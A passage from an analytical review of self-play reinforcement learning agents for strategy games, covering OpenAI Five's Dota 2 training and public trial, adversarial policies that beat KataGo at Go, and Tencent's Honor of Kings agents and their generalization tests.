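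DeepMind published AlphaStar's pseudocode, and other groups have built their own versions, including DI-star, a public platform for training StarCraft II agents. In a description on the software index Ecosyste.ms, DI-star's developers say they have trained a grandmaster-level agent and released a first version that plays only Zerg against Zerg. Because the platform is open, outsiders can run tests that DeepMind didn't, such as playing the same agent hundreds of times or putting it on a new map.

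*Pluto*, an agent for the older game StarCraft: Brood War, goes beyond AlphaStar by using a single network to play all three races. This is a step toward a more general agent, though only within one game. The network learned by self-play, but the agent also relies on outside structure. It chooses its opening from a list of named build orders, based on what has worked against the same opponent before.

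Training costs have fallen sharply. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, trained for a few thousand dollars, that far surpassed the best humans at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. But cheaper training doesn't necessarily mean less practice. In Generals.io, a simple online strategy game, players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy general. The developer's account of one agent, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports first place on the ladder and a record of 199 wins to 70 against the top two humans. That agent trained for 260 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for an AlphaStar agent by the estimate above. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but the Generals.io agent evidently didn't learn faster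 per step. Its training was cheaper because the simulator ran 10,000 times faster than before.

The same seems to be true of an agent for Warcraft III, an older Blizzard strategy game, which the Reddit user ToraxXx presented in October 2026. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent trained on one desktop computer, without human games or hand-written strategies, and beats the built-in "insane" opponent 90% of the time. That opponent sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. During training, the system kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games, a simple way to get the same benefit as DeepMind's preference for even matches. ToraxXx credited part of the success to making the game run faster.

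This is remarkable for one person with one computer, and it weakens the case that a strategy game of this kind is out of reach without human data. As a measurement, it is much weaker than AlphaStar's ladder result. The agent trained against the same scripted opponent it faced in the test, with only the income changed, so the 90% doesn't show how it would cope with a different style of play. Beating a built-in opponent is also a poor guide to human rank. AlphaStar's imitation networks beat StarCraft II's Elite opponent in 96% of Protoss games but were still more than 2,000 rating points short of grandmaster level.

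## OpenAI Five in Dota 2

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, six months before DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached grandmaster level. OpenAI Five learned almost entirely by self-play, using hand-written rewards and far more training games than AlphaStar, which started by learning from a large library of human games.

### An existing algorithm, scaled up

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent made of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. The network has about 159 million parameters, and much of it serves as a memory of the game so far. It acts 7.5 times a second. Each time, it receives about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could find out from the screen and menus, and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A 45-minute game takes about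 20,000 decisions.

OpenAI trained the network with an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Like AlphaStar's algorithm, PPO raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the network predicted. It also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, so one misleading batch of games is less likely to undo earlier training.

In its announcement of the victory, OpenAI (2019) admitted that it had expected to need more sophisticated ideas, but that the main thing it turned out to need was scale. Dota had seemed too long for a method like PPO, since a decision may pay off only many minutes later. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead training makes the agent look by a horizon H:

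H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time between decisions (0.133 seconds) and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9993 the horizon is about three minutes. A trained agent played better when the researchers lengthened its horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes. Plain PPO could therefore link actions to results that came thousands of decisions later.

The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version. It played the other 20% against older versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to handle strategies it had stopped using. Each older version had a score that fell when the current agent beat it, and the system picked high-scoring versions more often. AlphaStar's league also favored difficult opponents, but OpenAI Five had no equivalent of the league's exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in other agents.

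### What OpenAI supplied by hand

An agent can learn little from a victory alone about which of its 20,000 decisions were good, so OpenAI also rewarded events that players generally consider useful. Winning earned 5 points, destroying one of the outermost towers earned 2.25, and each unit of gold earned 0.006, while a hero's death subtracted 1. Team members chose these values based on their own knowledge of Dota. Heroes grow much more powerful during a match, so the late game would have dominated the learning if rewards had stayed constant. To prevent this, the system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played.

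Another rule determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρ by its own actions and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 3.8 and each of the others 0.3. At τ = 1, everyone receives 1. OpenAI started with a low value, which makes it easier for a hero to learn which of its own actions worked, and raised it to 1 over the course of training.

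These rewards gave the agent prior knowledge of the game, though it may not have needed them. In a small experiment without the intermediate rewards, the agent learned much more slowly but still came to beat a scripted opponent consistently. It did better than the agent in DeepMind's small experiments without human data, which remained below the level of the weakest built-in opponents. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show, however, that its agent could have reached professional level without the intermediate rewards.

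Scripts, rather than the neural network, bought items, chose which abilities to improve, and directed the courier that delivers purchases. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control extra units, and the agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

Limiting the game to 17 heroes made Dota much smaller. There are 4,900,896 ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, few enough that OpenAI could have the network estimate its chance of winning every matchup in advance. A conventional search program then used these estimates to choose heroes before a match. At 45 minutes a game, OpenAI Five's total practice comes to roughly 500 million games, enough to play each matchup about a hundred times. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion matchups, and almost all of them would have been new to OpenAI Five.

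OpenAI varied the training games to prepare the agent for unfamiliar situations, randomizing the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought. Some of these changes solved problems specific to Dota. For example, early versions of the agent learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful monster that kills unprepared heroes, and so never discovered that it was worth killing. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health, sometimes setting it close to zero, until the agent learned to attack it. The learning algorithm was general, but people used their knowledge of Dota to design the training games.

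### 45,000 years of practice

Training lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. At the largest scale, the system learned from a batch of about two million frames every two seconds. By the match against the champions, it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Berner and colleagues note that this figure covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to running the games and choosing the agent's actions.

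OpenAI estimated the total practice at about 45,000 years of Dota. That is about 10,000 times as much as a human professional has had, compared with 250 to 500 times for a single AlphaStar agent.

The method also depended on a constant supply of new games. Early in training, learning from each piece of play two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of progress, and eight repetitions seemed to prevent the agent from becoming competent. Berner and colleagues take this as a sign that their algorithms use experience inefficiently. A human player, by contrast, can learn a lot by watching one lost match several times.

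The agent did improve with more training. In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of play, it lost both its games at The International, Dota's annual world championship. OpenAI attributed the later victory mainly to eight times as much training computation. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although they played on the newest version of Dota, which only the final version had trained on.

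### The world champions and the public trial

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. The agent received all available information at every step, while a human has to click around the map and menus to find it. It also reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, against about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see, but this advantage was not comparable to AlphaStar's bursts of speed in January.

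Two games against OG couldn't show how the agent would cope with strategies that OG didn't try. The agent had already shown a possible weakness in an August 2018 exhibition, when it beat a team of very strong players but lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI also knew that clever strategies could beat its older one-against-one bot, so it let anyone play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019.

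In this trial, called Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. However, people had abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them before play had properly begun. Without those games the rate is

(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

Leaving out abandoned games is probably a little unfair to the agent, because people often quit when they are losing. A few of those games may have ended for technical reasons, so the fair win rate lies between the figures with and without them. Either way, the agent was extremely hard for the public to beat.

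The losses were not spread evenly across teams, though. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, a team would win all of a given three games about once in a million tries. These teams must have been much stronger than the rest or have found a tactic that worked. Still, according to GamesBeat, the teams that won at least once lost about three-quarters of their games.

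Berner and colleagues count OpenAI Five's defeats but don't analyze how the winners played. ONE Esports reported that the first win went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, after 45 minutes. OG had lost its two games in less than 40 minutes each. A long game would fit a weakness that the researchers saw earlier in training, when the agent relied entirely on large early fights and couldn't recover if its opponents avoided them. But the final agent had largely learned to gather resources when it was behind, and one long game is weak evidence that the flaw remained.

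Chollet wrote that ordinary players soon learned to beat the agent reliably, and he concluded that enormous practice had produced skill without the ability to handle novelty. The record supports his account for perhaps four of the 3,193 teams, and at least one of the winning teams was professional. "Reliably" is too strong for the winners as a group. But Chollet is right that the average hides the most interesting result, because an opponent who can win ten times has probably found a weakness that 45,000 years of self-play hadn't corrected. OpenAI retired the agent after the trial, so we don't know how many teams could have learned to do the same.

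Arena also had a cooperative mode, in which people and copies of the agent played on the same team. The agent had previously had only copies of itself as teammates, and OpenAI was surprised at how well it played with people. Testers said they felt supported by it. This is a modest sign of generalization, but it rests on players' impressions.

### Surgery: keeping a trained network when the game changes

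Dota's publisher, Valve, regularly changes the rules, heroes and items. OpenAI's engineers also kept adding inputs and actions to the network. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken months, so they developed techniques they called *surgery*, which fit an old network to a new version of the game without losing its skill. They used surgery more than twenty times in ten months.

In the simplest kind, the new network initially behaves exactly like the old one. Suppose the first layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, and the engineers want to add new inputs n, such as the time until a certain monster appears. They give the new inputs a weight of zero:

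y = Wx + 0 · n

The result is the same as before, whatever n is. During further training, the zeros change if the new information is useful. The engineers enlarge the network in a similar way. They add units with random incoming weights but set the outgoing weights to zero, so the new units don't affect the rest of the network at first.

New actions and rules are harder because no choice of weights can guarantee the same level of play. OpenAI usually introduced them gradually, starting with a small share of training games. It learned to be careful with the "buyback" action, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI suddenly moved this decision from a script to the network, the network made it badly, and the agent began to adjust its whole strategy to games in which everyone wasted buybacks.

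Surgery provides evidence of transfer, since skill learned on one version of Dota remained useful on the next. For some updates, the old policy played well enough that OpenAI could switch the game version and continue training. But the new version always closely resembled the old one, and the agent always got more practice on it. OpenAI adopted the last update eight days before the match against OG. At the project's average of 250 years of play per day, eight days allowed 2,000 years of practice, while OG's players had to adjust to the same update with a few days of ordinary play.

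To measure what surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second agent, *Rerun*, from the beginning on the final version of the game. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of what OpenAI Five had used, and then beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. The published settings also allow a rough estimate of its practice. Rerun went through about 56,000 rounds of training, with 32 batches in each round and 983,040 steps in each batch:

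56,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 0.133 seconds ≈ 7,400 years

So the method needs far less than 45,000 years of practice to reach this level. A more realistic figure is several thousand years, still well over a thousand times a professional's experience.

Berner and colleagues regard surgery as a success, and for their purposes it was, because twenty fresh training runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. But the agent that carried its skill through all those changes levelled off below Rerun, which started from scratch. Habits learned earlier may have held the first agent back, though Rerun also benefited from settings that OpenAI had discovered during the first ten months, so the comparison isn't clean. The 98% win rate also comes from games between two agents trained by the same method, so we can't assume that Rerun would have done better against people.

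### More heroes

The 17-hero limit is the most obvious difference between the game OpenAI Five played and full Dota 2. An experiment in the paper's Appendix P suggests that the limit would have been easy to lift. Berner and colleagues trained agents with hero pools of different sizes and compared how quickly they improved. With 80 heroes, early training was about 0.8 times as fast as with 17. They infer that an agent could master the larger pool with roughly 20% more training time, but warn that the slowdown might get worse later.

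OpenAI's experience suggests that it does. After the 2018 championship, the team spent several weeks training the agent with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but improved too slowly to reach a professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI didn't know why, but suggested that the network may have been too small, that the matchmaking may not have suited the larger pool, or that the agent may have needed more time to play the new heroes as well as the ones it had already mastered.

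These results are compatible. Much of basic Dota is the same for every hero, such as when to retreat and how to collect gold, so a larger pool needn't slow a beginner down much. Professional play depends more on the details of each hero and its opponents. The test in Appendix P could also have missed this difficulty, because it used only the five heroes common to all the training pools. It measured how much training on other heroes interfered with playing those five, and didn't measure how well the agent played the other 75.

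Chollet proposed testing how quickly a trained agent learns an unfamiliar hero, and neither experiment did this. Research on Honor of Kings later focused more on larger hero pools.

### A general method and a narrow agent

OpenAI Five could play only a restricted version of Dota 2, but there is better evidence that its training method is general. OpenAI used the same training platform, Rapid, to teach a robot hand to turn a block. OpenAI trained the hand's network entirely in simulation, and the hand could then turn a physical block. This problem was very different from Dota, with no opposing team, and the platform wasn't built around any feature of the game. But the hand had a separate network, trained without using anything OpenAI Five had learned about Dota.

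Berner and colleagues conjecture that their methods can solve any continuous game between two teams with opposite interests, if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. They don't test this on a second game. The conditions are also demanding, since most real problems have no fast and accurate simulator and many aren't contests between two sides.

Even where the conditions hold, the method would have needed human intervention. People chose the rewards for Dota, scripted the parts of the game the network didn't handle, and noticed that the agents weren't attacking Roshan. Some of this work may have been unnecessary. For instance, OpenAI penalized heroes for leaving assigned parts of the map, but the penalty showed little benefit in a later experiment. A team starting on a new game would still have to find out which interventions it needed.

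The conjecture also depends on what it means to "solve" a game. It is plausible for many games if solving one means beating the best human players. But OpenAI Five didn't solve even Dota if solving a game means that no opponent can reliably beat the system. There is much stronger evidence from Go that a system can beat the best human players and still lose reliably to some opponents.

### Trained adversaries in Go

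In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

Such a program is called an *adversary*. It plays a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself, and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can't see the numbers inside the network or make illegal moves. The researchers began with weaker, earlier versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

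Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers therefore trained another adversary against the protected program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before it loses the whole group. The unprotected program lost 97.3% of games when searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of a 50-game sample. A search that long takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

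The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs, so no list of ratings can put the three in a correct order. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "non-transitive" for cycles like this one and the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer at high levels of skill, so a cycle that includes a program as strong as KataGo is striking.

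People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This soon stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary was trained to find a new attack and KataGo was then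 trained against it. The second was a new Go program built with a transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
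| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | A ring attack adapted to it | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. More search can defeat some attacks, as the 4% figure shows, and the nine rounds made KataGo harder to exploit. But new adversaries beat every defended program under some superhuman or near-superhuman setting, and the attack that won 81% took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. KataGo failed to generalize even within a game it plays better than any human. It learned to handle each particular ring without learning the general rule, which an experienced player can explain to a novice.

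Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program has little reason to explore strange positions when its opponent is equally strong and plays the same way. They suggest that training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might work better, but they didn't test this.

KataGo's blunders count against it even if the contest is arguably unfair, because amateurs avoid them without special training. KataGo can't change between games, while the adversary trains against it for as long as necessary. Perhaps people also have strange weaknesses that we'd find if we could play a frozen copy of someone millions of times. But a human player would notice after a loss or two that rings were dangerous, and the ability to notice a new threat and adjust is part of what general intelligence is supposed to include.

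The Go results make OpenAI Five's Arena score less reassuring. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary used about 2,200 days of processor time to find and perfect its attack, and KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone exploited the flaw. The Arena's few days of games against human teams were a much weaker search for flaws. But Dota is a different game, and OpenAI Five had more variety in its training, so it might have held up better than KataGo.

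Ke Jie, an eight-time world Go champion, said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be incompetent (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He seems to have been describing the known exploit, and he offered no new games as evidence.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo without the ring attack. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points by choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and protecting his lead. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by playing well, whereas the expert who used the ring attack had beaten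 an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

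## Honor of Kings: new heroes and new opponents

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's heroes, and it fell short of professional level when OpenAI tried to add more. Researchers at Tencent, the publisher of Honor of Kings, trained a network that plays 40 of that game's heroes and beats professionals. They then released a smaller version of the game in which anyone can test how well a trained agent plays a hero it has never played before. This is close to the test that Chollet proposed for Dota 2.

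### 214 billion line-ups

In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ye, Chen and colleagues start from the number of possible line-ups, meaning ways to pick two opposing teams of five. With n heroes there are

C(n, 10) × C(10, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The first factor picks the ten heroes and the second splits them into two teams.

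| Heroes | Line-ups |
|---|---|
| 17 | 4.9 million |
| 40 | 214 billion |
| 101 (every hero in the game in October 2020) | 4.8 quadrillion |

Going from 17 heroes to 40 multiplies the number of possible line-ups by about 43,600. An agent that trains on random line-ups gets very little practice with each, and the right way to play a hero depends on the other nine. Those nine also keep changing their behavior, because copies of the same learning network control them.

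### Three stages of training

Tencent's solution was to start with easy matches and make them harder, an approach that machine learning researchers call a curriculum.

In the first stage, the researchers split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and divided each group into two fixed teams of five, using records of human matches to give both teams roughly equal chances of winning. A separate network then learned each of the four match-ups by self-play. Each network had only one match-up to learn, and its rating levelled off after about 72 hours.

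The second stage merged the four networks into one by *distillation*, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" networks. The student plays the fixed match-ups itself. In every situation it reaches, the teacher for that match-up supplies the probabilities with which it would choose each action, and its predictions of future reward. Training reduces the student's error, which for one situation is

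error = H(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities) + Σ (teacher's prediction − student's prediction)²

H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives a hero's retreat a probability of 100%, H is about 0.1 when the student gives it 90% and 2.3 when the student gives it 10%. Having the student play the games helps because its mistakes lead to situations that a teacher would have avoided, and the student can then be trained on the teacher's probabilities in those situations. After 48 hours the student was rated only slightly below its teachers.

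In the third stage, the student continued with self-play on random line-ups from the whole pool.

Ye and colleagues compared this curriculum with training on random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI did. The target was the rating of an agent trained with only ten heroes, because such an agent quickly reaches professional level. Every run used 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs.

| Heroes | Random line-ups from the start | Three stages |
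|---|---|---|
| 20 | 192 hours | 72 + 48 + 24 = 144 hours |
| 40 | Not there after 480 hours | 144 + 48 + 144 = 336 hours |

The curriculum cut training time by a quarter with 20 heroes. With 40 heroes, only the agent trained with the curriculum reached the target in the time allowed. After 480 hours, the agent without it was still 400 Elo points below the target, a gap at which it should score about 9% against the reference agent. OpenAI's difficulty with 25 heroes may therefore have come more from the order of training than from any basic limit of self-play.

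The team also changed PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. PPO uses the ratio between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the older policy that chose it. This ratio can become very large when thousands of machines play with slightly outdated versions of the network. If an action turned out badly (an advantage of −1) and the current policy is 50 times as likely to choose it, ordinary PPO counts it as −50, and a few such cases can ruin an update. Tencent's version limits this value to −3.

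A separate program chooses the heroes before a match. OpenAI could search every possible sequence of picks, but Tencent's 40 heroes allow too many sequences for that. Tencent's program instead searches a sample of promising sequences and uses a neural network to estimate how good each one is. In simulated matches, its teams won 86% of the time against random teams and 68% against teams made up of the heroes with the highest individual win rates.

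As in Dota 2, people supplied a good deal of knowledge by hand. The agent earned separate rewards for gold, kills, damage and attacks on towers, and destroying the enemy base earned 2.5 points, against 1 for a kill. These intermediate rewards probably did some of the agent's planning for it. Its discount factor was 0.998. If it acted every 0.133 seconds, the formula that Berner and colleagues use gives a horizon of

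0.133 / (1 − 0.998) ≈ 67 seconds

OpenAI Five's horizon was at least three minutes. An agent with a horizon of about a minute can hardly learn that destroying a tower early helps to win the match much later. It doesn't have to, because it gets a reward for attacking towers.

### Forty wins in 42 matches

From February to April 2020, Tencent held weekly matches between the 40-hero agent and professional teams. The company encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. The agent won 40 of 42 matches, or 95.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 99%. An earlier 20-hero version had won all 30 of its matches against professionals.

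Tencent then opened the agent to the public for the first five days of May. Only players at about the level of High King, the game's highest rank, could take part. They could play as often as they liked, and anyone who won received a title and rewards in the game. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%.

Speed doesn't seem to explain these results. The agent responded in 193 milliseconds and averaged 80.5 actions a minute, while top players averaged 80.3. It spent 5% of the time above 300 actions a minute, compared with 4% for the humans. The agent also seldom used the usual human opening, which sends certain types of hero to each of the three lanes. A professional coach called its distribution of resources "a bit weird but effective" and reported small gains in gold and experience after trying some of its methods.

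This is a much larger test than the Dota 2 trial, with a stronger group of opponents. But Ye and colleagues don't break down the agent's 14,767 losses by player, so we can't tell whether the agent just had occasional bad games or a few people had found a weakness, as may have happened with OpenAI Five.

The results do show one kind of generalization, to new combinations of familiar heroes. In Honor of Kings Arena, the research version of the game discussed below, one processor core plays about 60 short matches an hour. At that rate, 35,000 cores would play about 300 million matches in the 144 hours of the third stage, enough to cover 0.14% of the possible line-ups. Full matches with ten heroes must run more slowly, so the real share was probably smaller. Nearly every line-up the professionals faced was therefore new to the agent, and it still won.

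However, it had trained with all of those heroes. The tests didn't include the game's other 61 heroes, which were outside its pool. Tencent planned to add them through further training.

The agent's total practice is also uncertain, because Ye and colleagues report training hours and hardware rather than total playing time. Arena's matches run about 16 times faster than real time. If full matches ran as fast, 35,000 cores would produce about 21,000 years of play in 336 hours. The true figure is probably lower, but probably still far longer than a human career.

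### Honor of Kings Arena

*Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen et al., 2022) turned the game's one-against-one mode into a public research environment. Each side has one hero, so an agent doesn't have to cooperate, and a failure is easier to trace to the heroes. The environment includes 20 heroes, and Wei and colleagues treat each pairing of the agent's hero with an opponent's hero as a separate task, which makes 20 × 20 = 400 tasks.

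In the basic version, the agent receives 491 numbers at each step, which describe the health, position and abilities of both heroes, the nearby soldiers and towers, and the stage of the match. The layout is the same for all heroes, which should help the agent apply what it learned with one hero to another. Every 133 milliseconds the agent chooses a button to press, a direction and a target. For example, it may use its hero's second ability on the nearest soldier.

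The environment also supplies an *action mask*, a list of the actions that make sense at that moment. For instance, it rules out using an ability that is still recharging, or moving while an enemy's spell holds the hero in place. Wei and colleagues describe the mask as prior knowledge from experienced human players. An agent trained without it soon settled into a poor style of play and stopped improving. In Chollet's terms, the mask is a prior, and an agent's skill in Arena is partly due to it.

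The standard opponent is a script that the game's developers wrote by hand, with different rules for each hero. They aimed for the level of a human player at Gold, the third-lowest of eight ranks, which Wei and colleagues regard as entry level. Winning 90% of games against this script in Arena is therefore much less impressive than winning 90% against professionals.

### Years of practice to beat a beginner

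Wei and colleagues report that PPO needed about two billion samples to beat the script, in matches where both sides played the mage Diaochan. A sample is one decision, so

2,000,000,000 × 0.133 seconds ≈ 266 million seconds ≈ 8.4 years

The paper's measurements of training speed suggest a lower figure. A ten-core machine produces about 4.34 million samples an hour, and the paper lists how long training took with different numbers of cores. Multiplying the two gives the last two columns of this table.

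| Cores | Hours until the agent beat the script | Times each sample was used | Implied samples | Implied play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.16 | 23.8 | 340 million | 1.4 years |
| 256 | 1.67 | 10.6 | 190 million | 0.8 years |
| 512 | 1.08 | 5.2 | 240 million | 1.0 years |
| 2,048 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 790 million | 3.3 years |

The two estimates may differ because of how the researchers defined "beating" the script. Converted to hours of continuous play, 0.8 years is about 7,000 and 8.4 years is about 74,000. A person who needed 100 hours to reach Gold would have learned between 70 and 740 times as fast, and would have learned to play more than one hero and face more than one opponent.

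The table also suggests that agents can learn from less play if they train on each sample more times. With 256 cores, the network learned from each sample about ten times and needed a quarter as much play as with 2,048 cores. OpenAI found the opposite in Dota 2, where reusing samples slowed or stopped learning. The results may differ because a beginner-level script is much easier to beat than a good Dota team.

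### Changing the hero

For their main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained an agent to play Diaochan against a scripted Diaochan. They then tested it without further training on two series of tasks, with 98 matches per task. In one series, the agent still played Diaochan but faced other heroes, and in the other, it played other heroes against Diaochan.

They also tried two remedies. The first was to train one agent on five tasks, adding the heroes Luna, Ganjiangmoye, Zhongkui and Buzhihuowu (Mai Shiranui in English) to Diaochan. The second was to train five agents separately and distil them into a single network, much as in the second stage of Tencent's curriculum.

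| Agent | Test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Diaochan against Diaochan | The same task | 90% |
| The same agent | Playing against Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner | 0% |
| The same agent | Playing as Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner | 0% |
| Trained on five tasks, or distilled from five agents | Playing against Buzhihuowu | Nearly 100% |
| Trained on five tasks, or distilled from five agents | Playing as Buzhihuowu | Nearly 100% |

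The Diaochan agent's win rate also fell sharply on other heroes, though not always to zero. These drops are much too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error over 98 matches is about six points for a win rate around 90%.

Part of the reason is probably that some of the agent's inputs describe abilities that only certain heroes have. In matches between two Diaochans, the inputs for other heroes never change, so training can't teach the network what they mean. A new hero also changes what the agent's outputs do. The output that released Diaochan's first ability now releases one with a different range and effect, and the network has no way to find out what it does. A person would read the ability's description or press the button and watch.

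Wei and colleagues report that both remedies improved results on all the test tasks. But the near-perfect scores with Buzhihuowu are weak evidence of generalization, because Buzhihuowu was one of the five heroes in training. Wei and colleagues describe the first remedy as adding test settings to the training. The improvement with the 15 heroes left out of training is better evidence, because it means that some variety in training teaches an agent things that hold for heroes in general.

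How well an agent's skill transfers also depends on the hero it trained with. In Appendix H, the researchers repeated the experiment with five different training heroes and tested each agent on the other four. Agents trained with Luna or Buzhihuowu did better against new opponents than the rest. When the agents had to play new heroes themselves, the one trained with Buzhihuowu did best. Diaochan may therefore have been an unlucky choice for the main experiment, and an average over all 20 possible training heroes would be a fairer measure.

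The drop in wins also mixes the effect of facing unfamiliar opponents with differences in how hard those opponents are to beat. Even a perfect Diaochan player might lose more often to some heroes than to others, because heroes aren't equally strong and the scripts may play some of them better. To separate the two effects, we'd need to know how well an agent would do after practicing the new match-up. Later work by Tencent and university researchers provides something close to this.

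### Opponents of graded strength

If two training methods both produce agents that never beat Peiqinhu, both score zero, even if one agent loses narrowly and the other badly. This *floor effect* makes a win rate of zero a poor measurement. A *ceiling effect* occurs when all agents score nearly 100%, as the improved agents did with Buzhihuowu.

Wei and colleagues therefore added trained opponents of different strengths for each hero. For example, an agent playing Diaochan faces Buzhihuowu at several levels. Its progress may not show against a level it always beats or always loses to, but may be clear against another.

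*Hokoff* (Qu, Wang et al., 2024) provides a full ladder of such opponents. In one-on-one matches, each level mostly beats the one below. Level 3 wins 59% of its matches against level 2, a gap of about 63 Elo points, while level 4 wins 97% against level 3, a gap of about 600. An agent that climbs from level 2 to level 3 has therefore improved far less than one that climbs from level 3 to level 4. The ranking holds only for the heroes used to build the ladder.

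Another experiment in Arena shows how much the choice of opponent matters. Wei and colleagues trained agent A against the script, then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A.

| Match | Win rate of the first-named | 
|---|---|
| A against the script | 91% |
| B against A | 100% |
| B against the script | 81% |

B won every match against A but did worse than A against the script. Its results against the script also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points compared with 3 for A. B had learned to exploit A's particular weaknesses, as the adversary in Go did with KataGo.

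From these matches, the researchers calculated Elo ratings of 2,372 for A, 1,186 for B and 0 for the script, and they recommend Elo as the more comprehensive measure. In this case, the three win rates are more informative. A gap of 1,186 points means that A should beat B 99.9% of the time, but A always lost.

Agents trained and tested against one fixed opponent have the same problem. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes such an agent for a different MOBA with ten heroes. The agent trains mostly in a learned simulation of the game, always against the network that came with the game, and then plays real matches against that network. This may be an efficient way to learn, but a high win rate could reflect the same narrow skill that B had.

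### Recorded games and a fairer comparison

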